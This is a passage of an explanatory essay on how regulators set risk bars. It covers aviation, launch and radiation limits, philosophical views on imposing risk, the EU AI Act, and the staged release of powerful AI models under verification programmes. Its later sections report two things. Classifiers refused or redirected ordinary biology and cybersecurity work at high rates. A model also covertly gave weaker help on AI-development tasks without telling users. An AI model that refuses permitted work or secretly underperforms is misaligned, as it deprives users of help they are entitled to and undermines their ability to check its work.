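The company must also protect people against rare disasters, for example by being able to end a failing flight, or by showing that any reasonably foreseeable failure would cause no more than 0.001 expected casualties if it happened. Companies can satisfy many launch rules with a different method that is equally safe, but the FAA (2020) did not allow this for the individual and collective risk limits. A company that cannot meet those limits needs a waiver, and must explain why the waiver would serve the public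 interest and would not jeopardize public safety.

The FAA has a category between the participants and the public called neighbouring operations personnel, who work at the launch site but have no part in that particular launch. Their individual limit is 1 in 100,000 per launch, ten times the public's, and their collective limit is 2 expected casualties per 10,000 launches, twice the public's.

The FAA introduced these separate limits because a launch could force a site to evacuate other companies' workers, sometimes more than a thousand for much of a day. An industry committee wanted to stop counting anyone with a permanent badge as a member of the public, arguing that these workers "know and accept the risks" of the site. The FAA (2019) instead proposed applying the higher limit only to workers who had notice of the launch and had to be there for safety, security or other critical tasks.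 Janitors and administrators would still have to leave, however well they understood the danger, because interrupting routine work would do too little harm to justify the risk.

The FAA also declined to require training for these workers. The Air Force and NASA require either training or a trained escort for similar staff, but the FAA wrote that training was "not necessary to justify the slight increase in risk". The tenfold difference therefore rests mostly on how much the site needs the workers, and partly on notice. The FAA did not require expertise or signed consent. The workers remain third parties for insurance purposes, so they keep their claim to compensation despite the higher limit.

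The collective limit can be stricter than the individual one. At 2 in 10,000, it would allow no more than 20 neighbouring workers to face the maximum individual risk of 1 in 100,000. If 1,000 workers stayed, their average risk could be no more than 1 in 5 million, which is below the limit for an individual member of the public. But every limit applies to a single launch, so a worker who faced the maximum risk at 100 launches a year would have a yearly chance of serious injury or death of about 1 in 1,000. A limit on an AI tool's errors per answer would have the same weakness if a patient relied on the tool every day.

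### The safety continuum in aviation

The FAA certifies aircraft along what it calls a safety continuum, in which the rigour of certification depends on "the exposure of the public to risk" (*Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification*, 2025).

The FAA's *Summary of MOSAIC Final Rule in Safety Continuum View* (2025) compares the lower steps of the continuum. Experimental aircraft, including amateur-built ones, have no prescribed design standard. With few exceptions, their pilots may not carry paying passengers or fly over densely populated areas. Light-sport aircraft, used mostly for recreation and flight training, must meet industry standards, but the FAA does not approve each design. Above them are small aircraft whose designs the FAA approves, and most of these may carry paying passengers.

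The consent view fits fairly well where aviation's safety requirements are lowest. Someone who has built an aircraft in a garage knows its weaknesses better than any paying passenger could, and the restrictions on home-built aircraft bar paying passengers and keep the aircraft away from towns.

Higher up, advisory circular 23.1309-1E, the FAA's 2011 guidance on small aeroplanes, sets numerical limits for four classes of aeroplane. For each class, it limits the probability of any one catastrophic failure condition, a fault that would normally destroy the aircraft and kill several people. It also sets how rigorously the software must be developed, on a scale from D up to A.

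| Class | Typical aeroplane | Limit for each catastrophic fault, per flight hour | Rigour for primary software |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | One piston engine, up to 6,000 lb | 1 in a million | C |
| II | Several engines or a turbine, up to 6,000 lb | 1 in 10 million | C |
| III | Over 6,000 lb | 1 in 100 million | B |
| IV | Commuter aeroplane | 1 in a billion | A |

The required level of safety rises at every step, and the standard of evidence rises at the top two steps. Airliners, which the FAA regulates separately under part 25, have the same 1-in-a-billion limit as commuter aeroplanes.

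The FAA derived these limits from accident records. In poor visibility, small single-engine aeroplanes had about one fatal accident per 10,000 flight hours. Failures of aircraft systems caused roughly 10% of these, or one per 100,000 hours. The FAA assumed that about ten different faults could be catastrophic and divided this rate equally among them, which allowed each fault one per million hours. NASA slides give the equivalent calculation for airliners. They start from one fatal accident per million hours, take the same 10%, and divide by 100 possible faults to get one per billion hours for each.

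A single fault is allowed to be 1,000 times as likely in the small aeroplane as in the airliner, but the airliner has ten times as many faults to add together, so the overall difference is a factor of 100. The allowance for all catastrophic system failures combined is 1 per 100,000 hours in the small aeroplane and 1 per 10 million in the airliner. According to the slides, people have mistaken these design targets for public safety targets. The original goal was that new equipment or automation should not raise the rate of fatal accidents.

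Pilot skill does little to explain why some classes of aircraft face stricter failure limits than others. Airline crews have far more training than most weekend pilots, yet their aircraft face the strictest limit. If the FAA set looser limits for skilled operators, airliners would be allowed to fail more often than two-seaters. The FAA does mention training and experience, along with stall speed and workload, among the factors that affect how well a pilot handles a failure.

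The number of people on board and what they can reasonably expect are better explanations. Airline passengers cannot inspect the aircraft or choose the captain, so they rely on someone else to do both. The FAA has sometimes used size alone. The Air Current, an aviation news site, reported that the agency had dropped a proposal for stricter rules on electric vertical take-off aircraft that carry passengers for hire, and had instead set four levels based only on passenger seats and weight.

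The 2025 MOSAIC rule expanded the light-sport category. It removed the weight limit, raised the seat limit for aeroplanes from two to four, and increased the top speed from 120 to 250 knots. The FAA also wrote new design and production requirements for these aircraft. The changes for pilots took effect in October 2025 and those for aircraft certification in July 2026.

Aerospace America notes that a sport pilot needs 20 hours of training, against at least 40 for a private pilot. Sport pilots may now fly four-seat aeroplanes but may still carry only one passenger. They need extra training and an instructor's endorsement to fly at night or to fly aircraft with retractable landing gear. The FAA thus gave lightly trained pilots access to more capable aircraft without letting them put more passengers at risk.

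The FAA justified the expansion partly by the category's good safety record since 2004. It also hoped that people would switch from riskier aircraft. The FAA's *Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification (MOSAIC)* aims partly to make light-sport aircraft more attractive than aircraft lower on the safety continuum. A hobbyist who finds factory-built aeroplanes too limited may choose an experimental one with no prescribed design standard. Similarly, a patient who cannot get an approved dosing tool may ask a general chatbot. A regulator should count that risk when deciding how strict to be.

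### AI in the cockpit

Aviation regulators have not treated a pilot's licence as a reason to ask for less evidence about AI. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, the FAA proposed using the safety continuum, so that experience with lower-risk uses informs higher-risk ones. It distinguished AI that stays fixed after training from AI that keeps learning in service, which may no longer behave like the version the agency approved. It also advised against describing AI as a person, because responsibility should stay with the people who design and use it.

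The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by how it shares work with people. In its 2024 concept paper, level 1 covers tools that assist people, level 2 systems that work in a team with them, and level 3 more independent automation. Developers must give evidence about the system, and EASA also wanted pilots and other users to be trained in the particular features of AI. In November 2025 it proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, which dealt with levels 1 and 2.

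### Radiation doses and the risk of death at work

The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) is an independent body whose advice underlies most national rules. In 2007 it recommended limits of 20 millisieverts a year for workers, averaged over five years, and 1 millisievert a year for members of the public. A millisievert is a unit of radiation dose, adjusted for how much harm the radiation is likely to do. The limits exclude natural background radiation and patients' own medical treatment.

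The ICRP's advice on pregnant workers helps to separate consent from training. A pregnant worker can accept a risk for herself but not for the foetus. The ICRP advises that, once she declares the pregnancy, the foetus should receive no more than about 1 additional millisievert before birth, similar to the limit for the public.

The other group is relatives and friends who knowingly help care for a patient after radiation treatment. The ICRP considers about 5 millisieverts per episode reasonable for them, although they have no professional training. This figure is not a rigid limit, and a dose per episode is not directly comparable with a dose per year. Still, the figure suggests that people who are willing and have a good reason to be there can accept a higher dose than strangers can. Workers at a launch site have a similar reason to stay.

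In 2001, the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) suggested more general limits on the tolerable risk of death: 1 in 1,000 a year for workers, and 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them in the wider interest of society. Employers must still reduce risks below these limits as far as is reasonably practicable. HSE used the same lower threshold for both groups, considering a risk of about 1 in a million a year broadly acceptable and in need of little further attention.

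### What the ratios measure

| Measure | Stricter limit | Looser limit | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Individual casualty risk per launch | Public: 1 in a million | Neighbouring workers: 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| Expected casualties per launch | Public: 0.0001 | Neighbouring workers: 0.0002 | 2 |
| Yearly radiation dose | Public: 1 millisievert | Workers: 20 millisieverts on average | 20 |
| Highest tolerable yearly risk of death (HSE) | Public: 1 in 10,000 | Workers: 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
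| Broadly acceptable yearly risk of death (HSE) | Public: 1 in a million | Workers: 1 in a million | 1 |
| All catastrophic system failures per flight hour | Airliner: 1 in 10 million | Small single-engine aeroplane: 1 in 100,000 | 100 |

The upper limits for individual workers are 10 to 20 times those for the public. It would be convenient to treat this difference as the extra risk that informed consent permits, and to apply it to AI.

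Chauncey Starr, an American engineer, found a much larger ratio in 1969. For a similar benefit, the public seemed to accept about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing and hunting, as from involuntary ones, such as electric power supply. Starr compared the death rates of various activities with estimates of their benefits, assuming that people's behaviour reveals the risks they accept.

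Later researchers doubted both Starr's figure and his method. In 1975 Harry Otway and Jerry Cohen reanalysed his data and found that the results depended heavily on the assumptions. Behaviour is also an unreliable sign of acceptance, because skiers may not know the death rate, and people living near a power station may have had no practical way to refuse it.

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people directly about the risks of 30 activities and technologies. Participants would tolerate more risk when it was voluntary, but also when it was familiar or under their control. These features often occur together. A skier, for example, chooses the slope, knows it and can stop halfway down. It is therefore hard to say how much of Starr's ratio is due to consent.

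The ratios between radiation limits for workers and for the public have the same problem. Radiation workers usually have more training than the public and have in some sense agreed to the risk. They are also paid, wear devices that record their dose, and have employers who can move them to other duties if it gets too high. They can resign, though that may cost them their income. The public includes children, who are more sensitive to radiation, and people who may live near a source all their lives. Any of these differences could justify a higher limit for workers.

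None of these ratios compares trained and untrained people who are otherwise alike. The launch rules provide the most direct evidence about training, because the FAA considered whether the tenfold allowance depended on training and decided it did not.

Most professional uses of AI also lack the features that make the workers' limits defensible. A pharmacist's salary does not compensate the patient for a wrong dose. No equivalent of a radiation badge tracks the small errors a patient is exposed to over a year, and a hospital patient may not know that an AI tool is being used, let alone have the chance to refuse it. The consent argument works better when the operator bears most of the risk, as when a programmer runs an AI agent on a computer that holds only their own files. If the agent can also access a customer database, the argument no longer holds, because its errors could harm the customers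 too.

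## The case for setting the bar by those who never agreed to the risk

Some argue that a regulator should set the safety bar for the least protected person the system can harm, because an operator's training and consent cannot waive the protection owed to people who never agreed to the risk. For the dosing assistant, that person might be an unconscious patient, who cannot question a dose, or the cyclist, who has never heard of the assistant.

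On this view, a hospital can still use the errors its pharmacists catch as evidence that it meets the bar. But it cannot use their licences to justify leaving a hospital patient with more risk than the regulator would allow for a patient at home.

A bar for the least protected person can be much stricter than one for the average person. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the assistant errs in 2% of its answers. Pharmacists catch 90% of the errors by day but only 50% on the night shift, when they handle a quarter of prescriptions. They therefore miss errors in 0.2% of answers by day and 1% at night, or 0.4% overall. If the bar is 0.4%, the assistant meets it on average but not for night patients. The hospital would have to add night staff, use the assistant only by day, or wait for a version that errs in 0.8% of its answers.

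### The trouble with requiring consent

In *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, Hansson (2018) sorts the people affected by a decision into three roles: those exposed to the risk, those who benefit and those who decide. One person can have several roles, and some combinations are ethically problematic. A patient who uses the dosing assistant at home has all three. A hospital patient is exposed and benefits, but the hospital decides. The cyclist is exposed but neither benefits nor decides.

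A calculation of expected harm leaves out these roles and how unevenly a risk falls. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (Hansson, 2007) compares a 90% chance of death for one person with a 1% chance for each of a hundred people. The first option has 0.9 expected deaths and the second has 1, so a rule that minimizes expected deaths selects the first. Someone could reasonably object that this is unfair to the one person.

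An alternative is to give everyone a right not to be put at risk by others. In 1974 the American philosopher Robert Nozick asked whether imposing even a slight probability of a rights-violating harm on someone also violates that person's rights. If it does, nobody may drive through a town where other people live, because driving slightly raises their chance of dying. Requiring everyone's actual consent has the same result, which philosophers call the problem of paralysis, because any resident could veto any driver.

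Nozick also saw a difficulty with applying the right only above a certain probability of harm. People who think that stealing a penny violates someone's rights do not recognize a minimum size of harm, so it is hard to see why they should recognize a minimum probability. Holm (2016), in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, examines thresholds and a duty to compensate for every infringement, and finds serious practical problems with each. Regulators do set workable thresholds, such as the one-in-a-million limit for a rocket launch, but that does not explain why a person's right should begin there.

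Hansson argues that people have a right not to be exposed to risk, but that a fair exchange can override it. For example, people may endanger their neighbours by driving because their neighbours may do the same to them. The exchange can involve different kinds of risk and benefit, as long as it belongs to an equitable social system that works to the advantage of the person exposed. It doesn't require each person's explicit agreement, so no individual can veto it.

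The risk to hospital patients could pass this test if the dosing assistant reduces the errors they already face. The cyclist benefits less directly, but may be a patient next year, and safer prescribing should mean fewer sedated drivers. Other uses of AI look harder to defend as an exchange. A job applicant rejected by a recruiter's software cannot screen the recruiter in return. The employer would therefore have to show that the software also makes hiring better for applicants, which it does not do for any group it consistently serves worse than the old method did.

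### Justifying a risk to each person

Contractualism, a theory associated with the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, offers a more exact test. An action is wrong if any principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Contractualists compare individual complaints one at a time and do not add them up, so saving one person's life takes priority over preventing any number of mild headaches. This seems well suited to protecting the least protected person. But contractualists disagree about whether to judge a risky policy by each person's prospects beforehand (the ex ante view) or by the harm someone will predictably suffer (the ex post view).

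Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, discusses an example from Johann Frick, who defends the ex ante view. A virus will kill a million children unless someone produces one of three vaccines:

- The first saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg.
- The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death.
- The third keeps 999,000 children healthy but is certain to fail 1,000 others, whom doctors have already identified by their genes.

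Frick ranks the second vaccine best and the third worst, though each would leave about 1,000 children dead. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the second vaccine has an expected value of 9.99 for every child, against 8 for the first. Whoever chose the second could therefore tell each family that it was the best choice for their child, but no one who chose the third could say this to the families of the 1,000 children it was sure to fail. On the ex post view, the second vaccine is also unacceptable, because some child will almost certainly die from that choice, and a child who dies has a stronger complaint than one left with a paralysed leg.

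Most AI tools resemble a mixture of the second and third vaccines. If the dosing assistant lowers the risk for every patient, as far as anyone can tell, each patient has a reason to accept it, even though it will harm a few. But if its developer knows it does worse than existing practice for people with failing kidneys, the developer cannot justify it to those patients by pointing to the average improvement.

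Rüger objects to Frick that the ex ante view gives too much weight to ignorance. Suppose doctors know the third vaccine will fail exactly 1,000 children but have lost the list of names. Every child's prospects are then as good as with the second vaccine, so the ex ante view permits the third. Rüger finds it implausible that losing the list could make the vaccine acceptable, since the same number of children die with or without it.

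A developer that never breaks down its test results by kidney function can similarly say that, for all it knows, the tool is good for everyone. Frick's defence of acting in ignorance applies when finding out would be unreasonably expensive, so it wouldn't excuse a developer who could run the comparison in an afternoon. Still, Rüger's example is a good reason to include subgroup testing in the evidence bar, because a regulator cannot protect the least protected patients without knowing who they are.

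### Compensation and a say in the rules

The ex post view again seems to lead to paralysis. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, imagines ten million people who live under flight paths but do not benefit from flying. Each has a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of severe injury from falling debris, so about ten of them are likely to be injured. One victim is Jeb, an Amish farmer who loses an arm. Jeb has a stronger complaint than any passenger who would lose a holiday if flying were banned, which suggests that nobody may fly.

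Endörfer argues that compensation solves much of this problem. If $500,000 fully makes up for the injury, and Jeb is sure to receive it, he no longer has a decisive complaint. Defenders of the ex ante view have trouble explaining why Jeb should get the money. Before the accident, a one-in-a-million chance of $500,000 is worth 50 cents, so an airline could give everyone under the flight path 50 cents and owe the victims nothing more. Endörfer considers that callous. Defenders might reply that people are risk-averse and would rather have the insurance. But most people would accept some amount in advance instead, and those who then lost an arm would have only that payment.

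The cyclist is in much the same position as Jeb. On Endörfer's argument, a hospital or developer would have to guarantee compensation before exposing the cyclist to a risk. The RISE Act, by contrast, could leave the cyclist with nobody to sue.

Compensation also has limits, since no payment restores a dead patient. Hayenhjelm, in *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint*, proposes that it is wrong to impose a risk of harm that could be repaired in principle but exceeds what anyone could realistically repair. That would count against a small, uninsured developer releasing a tool that could injure thousands of people at once, even if each person's risk were tiny.

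If developers and hospitals alone decide whether an exchange is fair or a payment sufficient, they are judging an arrangement that benefits them. Patients' representatives could sit on the committee that buys the software, and regulators could consult people affected by its results. This would give the people exposed to the risk some influence without giving each of them a veto, though a representative may know little about the bystanders.

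Some philosophers replace actual participation with a thought experiment in which people choose rules without knowing what position they will hold. John Rawls thought they would make the worst position as good as possible, which is close to setting the bar by the least protected person. John Harsanyi thought they would choose the rules with the highest average expected well-being, which is closer to the expected-harm formula. Hansson doubts that the exercise helps with actual risks, because uncertainty about one's position is nothing like uncertainty about whether a machine will fail.

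### Risk and danger

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann defined a risk as possible damage that follows from one's own decision, and a danger as possible damage from outside. A sailor who knows about pirates and chooses to cross the Atlantic takes a risk of capture. A slave forced aboard the same ship faces a danger, though the pirates may be equally likely to capture either of them.

*Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) applies Luhmann's distinction between risk and danger to AI. The practitioner who uses the system takes a risk, while the people affected by the resulting decision face a danger. The paper follows Luhmann in linking trust to risk alone, so it makes little sense to ask people to trust an AI system when they have no say in its use. They can instead be critical of the institution that uses it. For example, someone may have good reason to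 distrust an insurer's health-scoring software, even if independent agencies have certified it, because the insurer earns more by overestimating illness.

Members of the public can be on either side of Luhmann's distinction between risk and danger. A carer who uses the dosing assistant for a father with dementia takes a risk, while the father faces a danger, as a hospital patient does. Telling a patient about the assistant helps to turn the danger into a risk only if the patient can also refuse its use. When a hospital accepts an error rate of 0.4%, it does so mostly on behalf of other people.

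People who face a danger also depend on someone else's estimate of it. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson points out that the possibility of the experts being wrong may be a dominant part of the risk for a non-expert. A pharmacist who has worked with the assistant for a year has some basis for believing the 0.4% figure, but the patient has only the hospital's word. That is a reason to require strong evidence even when the operators are satisfied.

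### Professional users under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, is the clearest legal example of this approach. Its most detailed requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. According to the European Parliament's guide *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), a system can qualify as high-risk if it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and product law requires an outside body to assess it. A system can also qualify if it has a use listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes screening job applicants, marking exams, examining asylum claims and helping judges interpret the law.

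Professionals operate most of these systems, but the Act does not exempt a system for that reason. The dosing assistant would probably be high-risk in both its hospital and home versions, whereas in the United States the hospital version might not count as a device. Article 6 exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform only a narrow procedural task. That exemption depends on how much the system influences a decision, not on the qualifications of the person making it.

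Article 14 mainly concerns design. Developers must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively, with measures that suit its risks, autonomy and setting. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly, and disregard or reverse it
- stop the system safely

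When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, the Act requires two competent, trained people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. It allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

Article 26 concerns deployers, the organizations and individuals who use AI professionally. They must follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Deployers must tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about them. This duty does not cover systems that are high-risk only as regulated products, so it would not by itself oblige a hospital to tell patients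 about the dosing assistant.

The EU AI Act places extra duties on professional users, whom it calls deployers. Someone who uses an AI system to care for their father at home is not a deployer, because the definition excludes personal use. The father is at least as exposed as a hospital patient, but only the developer has duties that protect him. Article 9 requires developers to consider the knowledge and training they can expect of deployers, so operators' training can still affect the design. It also requires them to consider likely harm to children and other vulnerable groups.

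The Act sets no uniform numerical bar. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires anyone to measure what share of errors operators catch. A hospital could give its pharmacists certificates, a stop button and full authority to override the assistant, and they might still miss most of its errors.

Most of these requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act on July 27, 2026. It postponed the requirements for Annex III systems by 16 months, to December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by a year, to August 2, 2028. CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026) describes the risk classes and the main high-risk obligations as generally unchanged. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards to help developers show compliance.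 The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management.

The amendments also weakened Article 4, the AI literacy duty, which is not limited to high-risk systems. The original text, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 4 AI literacy*, required developers and deployers to do their best to ensure that their staff had a "sufficient level" of literacy. They must now take measures to support the development of that literacy, but need not guarantee any individual a particular level. A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls this a binding obligation of means and notes that EU lawmakers rejected a purely voluntary version. Article 26 still requires competent overseers for high-risk systems, but until the new dates on which it starts to apply, the weaker literacy duty is the Act's main training requirement.

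### The cost of withholding a tool

A strict bar can also harm people who never agreed to it. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, by the legal scholar Raposo (2026), argues that the EU overregulates high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendments mostly gained time instead of fixing this. If the rules keep a tool off the market that a competent professional could use to help clients, those clients lose that help, so they also count among the people who bear the risk.

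Suppose a hospital fills 100,000 prescriptions a year, and patients receive 1,000 wrong doses (1%) without an AI dosing assistant and 600 (0.6%) with one. A regulator that requires an error rate of 0.4% or lower would reject the assistant. Patients would then receive 400 more wrong doses a year than with it, a risk that unconscious patients did not consent to either.

This objection is strong against a fixed bar that ignores the alternative, but much weaker against a rule that nobody exposed should be worse off than under existing practice. Suppose that 5,000 of the prescriptions are for people with failing kidneys, and that the assistant raises their wrong doses from 100 to 200 while cutting everyone else's from 900 to 400. The total falls from 1,000 to 600, but the kidney patients are worse off. If the hospital uses the assistant for everyone except them, the total falls to 500 and no group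 is worse off. Besides catching errors, a trained pharmacist knows which patients to exclude.

Sometimes a regulator cannot separate the people an AI system would harm from those it would benefit. A hospital may not be able to tell which patients an AI assistant serves badly, and a regulator cannot keep cyclists off the roads. The regulator then has to weigh a benefit to many people against harm to a few, and the case for approval is stronger if the victims can count on compensation.

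The objection also assumes that the clients receive the benefit. If the hospital uses the assistant to employ fewer pharmacists, and wrong doses rise from 1% to 1.2%, the hospital gains while the patients take on more risk. The pharmacists' competence does not make that fair unless the savings pay for something that leaves those patients better off overall.

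## The case for giving powerful models to vetted users first

Some AI capabilities can both protect and harm people. A model that finds security flaws in software can help a hospital repair its systems or help a criminal break into them. Supporters of staged release argue that developers should give such a model to defenders and researchers first, and release it more widely only once safeguards can block most misuse. People who don't use the model also benefit if, for example, their local hospital fixes a flaw before anyone exploits it.

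### From GPT-2 to structured access

OpenAI tried staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that continued text. In February it published only a small version, because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. Before publishing the larger versions, it shared them with a few research groups. It published larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

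OpenAI could not take back a version of GPT-2 once people had downloaded it. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, summarize two later papers on this problem. In 2022 Toby Shevlane proposed structured access, in which a developer offers a model's capabilities through a controlled interface so that it can monitor use, enforce rules and withdraw access. A year later Irene Solaiman described release as a gradient from fully closed to fully open, with staged release, hosted access and downloadable weights in between. The developer gives up some control with each step towards openness. Toh and Jain also cite researchers who undid the safety training of a large downloadable model for under $200 of computing.

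### The stages now in use

Developers now tend to release their most capable models in four stages, which can overlap. Employees use the model first. At Anthropic, for example, protein designers used a model called Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold before any customer had it. Even at this stage, a model can harm outsiders if a test goes wrong.

Government evaluators may come next. In an April 2026 post, *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all*, OpenAI reported giving GPT-5.4-Cyber to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute so they could test its cyber capabilities and safeguards. Vetted partners are the third stage, and the general public is the fourth. Some models never reach the public, or reach it only in a version with more safeguards.

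### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

By early 2026, developers were treating cybersecurity as a serious risk. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had classified GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February, as its first model with high cybersecurity capability. In April, Anthropic went further and gave Claude Mythos Preview only to about 50 organizations, which used it to look for flaws in important software under a programme called Project Glasswing.

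Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2, 2026) announced that about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries were joining the project, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. It was therefore choosing users largely by how many other people depended on their software.

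Anthropic also expected other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. That put a rough limit on the defenders' head start. As an invented example, suppose such a model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software and maintainers can fix 100 a month. After a six-month head start, attackers with a similar model would find 400 flaws still open. If maintainers can fix only 20 a month, attackers would find 880.

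The first partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws within about two months. But Anthropic wrote that the bottleneck had become checking, disclosing and fixing flaws, so this number overstates how much safer the software became. Users also have to install each fix quickly. In one test, Mythos needed only 31 minutes to write an attack on a Windows flaw that was already public, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*.

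### One model in two versions

Anthropic wrote in its June 2 post that it had not built safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. On June 9 it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone, saying that months of work had made the safeguards robust enough. Outside testers had examined the safeguards, but Anthropic decided when they were good enough.

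On the same day, Glasswing partners received Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic also planned a version for selected biologists that would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones. Vetted users thus get fewer restrictions in their own field and the same restrictions as the public in other fields.

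The public version relies on classifiers, separate AI systems that check for possible misuse. When a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered in place of Fable 5, and the user saw a notice. The same happened when someone seemed to be collecting Fable's answers to train a competing model. Anthropic set the classifiers to be cautious, knowing they would also catch harmless requests, and chose to redirect most requests about biology and chemistry.

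Anthropic reported that Fable 5 fell back to the older model in less than 5% of sessions on average. Independent testers found higher rates, though in tests rather than ordinary use. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions. Another firm, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

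These figures are compatible because a large effect on a small group may barely change the average. If biologists accounted for 2% of sessions and all of those sessions fell back, they would add only two percentage points to the overall rate. In August, Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research and drug development. Most of the public loses little from such safeguards, but experts the company has not vetted may lose most of the benefit in their own field.

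Fortune (2026) reported at launch that Anthropic's Fable would deliberately give weaker help with certain work on AI development without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Critics objected that a tool should either do what it is asked or tell the user that it won't. Hidden weakening also makes it harder for professionals to check the tool's work, because an expert who knows its usual limits can't allow for one that the developer conceals.

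### From version 5 to version 5.2

Anthropic gradually made the public safeguards less intrusive, though it introduced a stricter cybersecurity classifier when it restored Fable 5 after the US government suspended access in June. It released version 5.1 on September 1. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions, and roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users. But an Anthropic help page still told version 5.1 users to expect fallbacks on a large fraction of biology questions that could serve both good and harmful ends.

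Anthropic continued the arrangement on November 9 with *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable 5.2, and organizations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. Both again use the same underlying model and cost the same.

The scores on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page give some idea of how much performance the public version, Fable, loses. On a test of scientific research by AI agents, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. On two cybersecurity tests and one of protein design, Anthropic lists only the Mythos score for version 5.2, so the page does not show how much the safeguards limit specialists in those areas.

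Vetted and public users both give up some privacy. Since June, Anthropic has by default kept all prompts to Fable and Mythos models, and their answers, for 30 days, including those of business customers. It keeps them to detect attacks that are visible only across many requests, and to find harmless requests that the classifiers flagged. It has promised not to train models on this data, to log every time an employee looks at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

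Some businesses cannot accept data retention, for instance because their prompts contain confidential records. Anthropic has therefore developed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will let automated monitoring run on data in the customer's own systems. Until it is available, eligible members of Anthropic's cybersecurity programme who already had an exemption from data retention can keep it for Mythos 5.2.

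### Anthropic's verification programmes

Security professionals now apply through the Cyber Verification Program, which has had three tiers since October 2026. The table is based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page. A red team is a group that attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who may apply | Maximum users | Target time for a decision |
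| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming and ranking flaws | Organizations and individuals | No default limit for organizations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorized attacks on systems, and building tools for them | Organizations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations | 25 | None |

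Every tier includes Mythos 5.2, so the tiers differ in what the safeguards allow, not in the model's capability. Approval does not relax the biology safeguards. Even in the highest tier, Anthropic prohibits extortion, physical damage, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious intent.

Individuals prove who they are with a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations give their legal name, address and registration number. Both describe the security work they do. For the two higher tiers, an organization must also attest that it runs background checks, controls the devices its staff use and uses phishing-resistant logins. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access with the US government.

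The equivalent for biologists is newer. In August 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was working with the US government to set up an access programme for life scientists and had enrolled the first participants. By November, researchers could apply for access to Mythos 5.2 through a Life Sciences Verification Program.

### Access to results without access to the model

A developer can also give people a model's results without letting them instruct the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that misuse is most likely when a user can steer a model directly, and much less likely when the user receives only a particular output, such as a software fix. Customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product can have Mythos scan their own code. They receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes, but they cannot ask Mythos to write an attack.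 A person must approve each fix.

The same idea applies to vetted users' work for clients. With Anthropic's approval, a security firm can use the model for a client, as long as the firm's staff review the finished work and the client never sees the raw output. Anthropic also accepts applications for some defensive products, but not yet for any that let their users direct the model.

A home version of the dosing assistant might return one dose for one prescription and answer no other questions. That would make it far less useful to a poisoner, but it wouldn't prevent honest mistakes.

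### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

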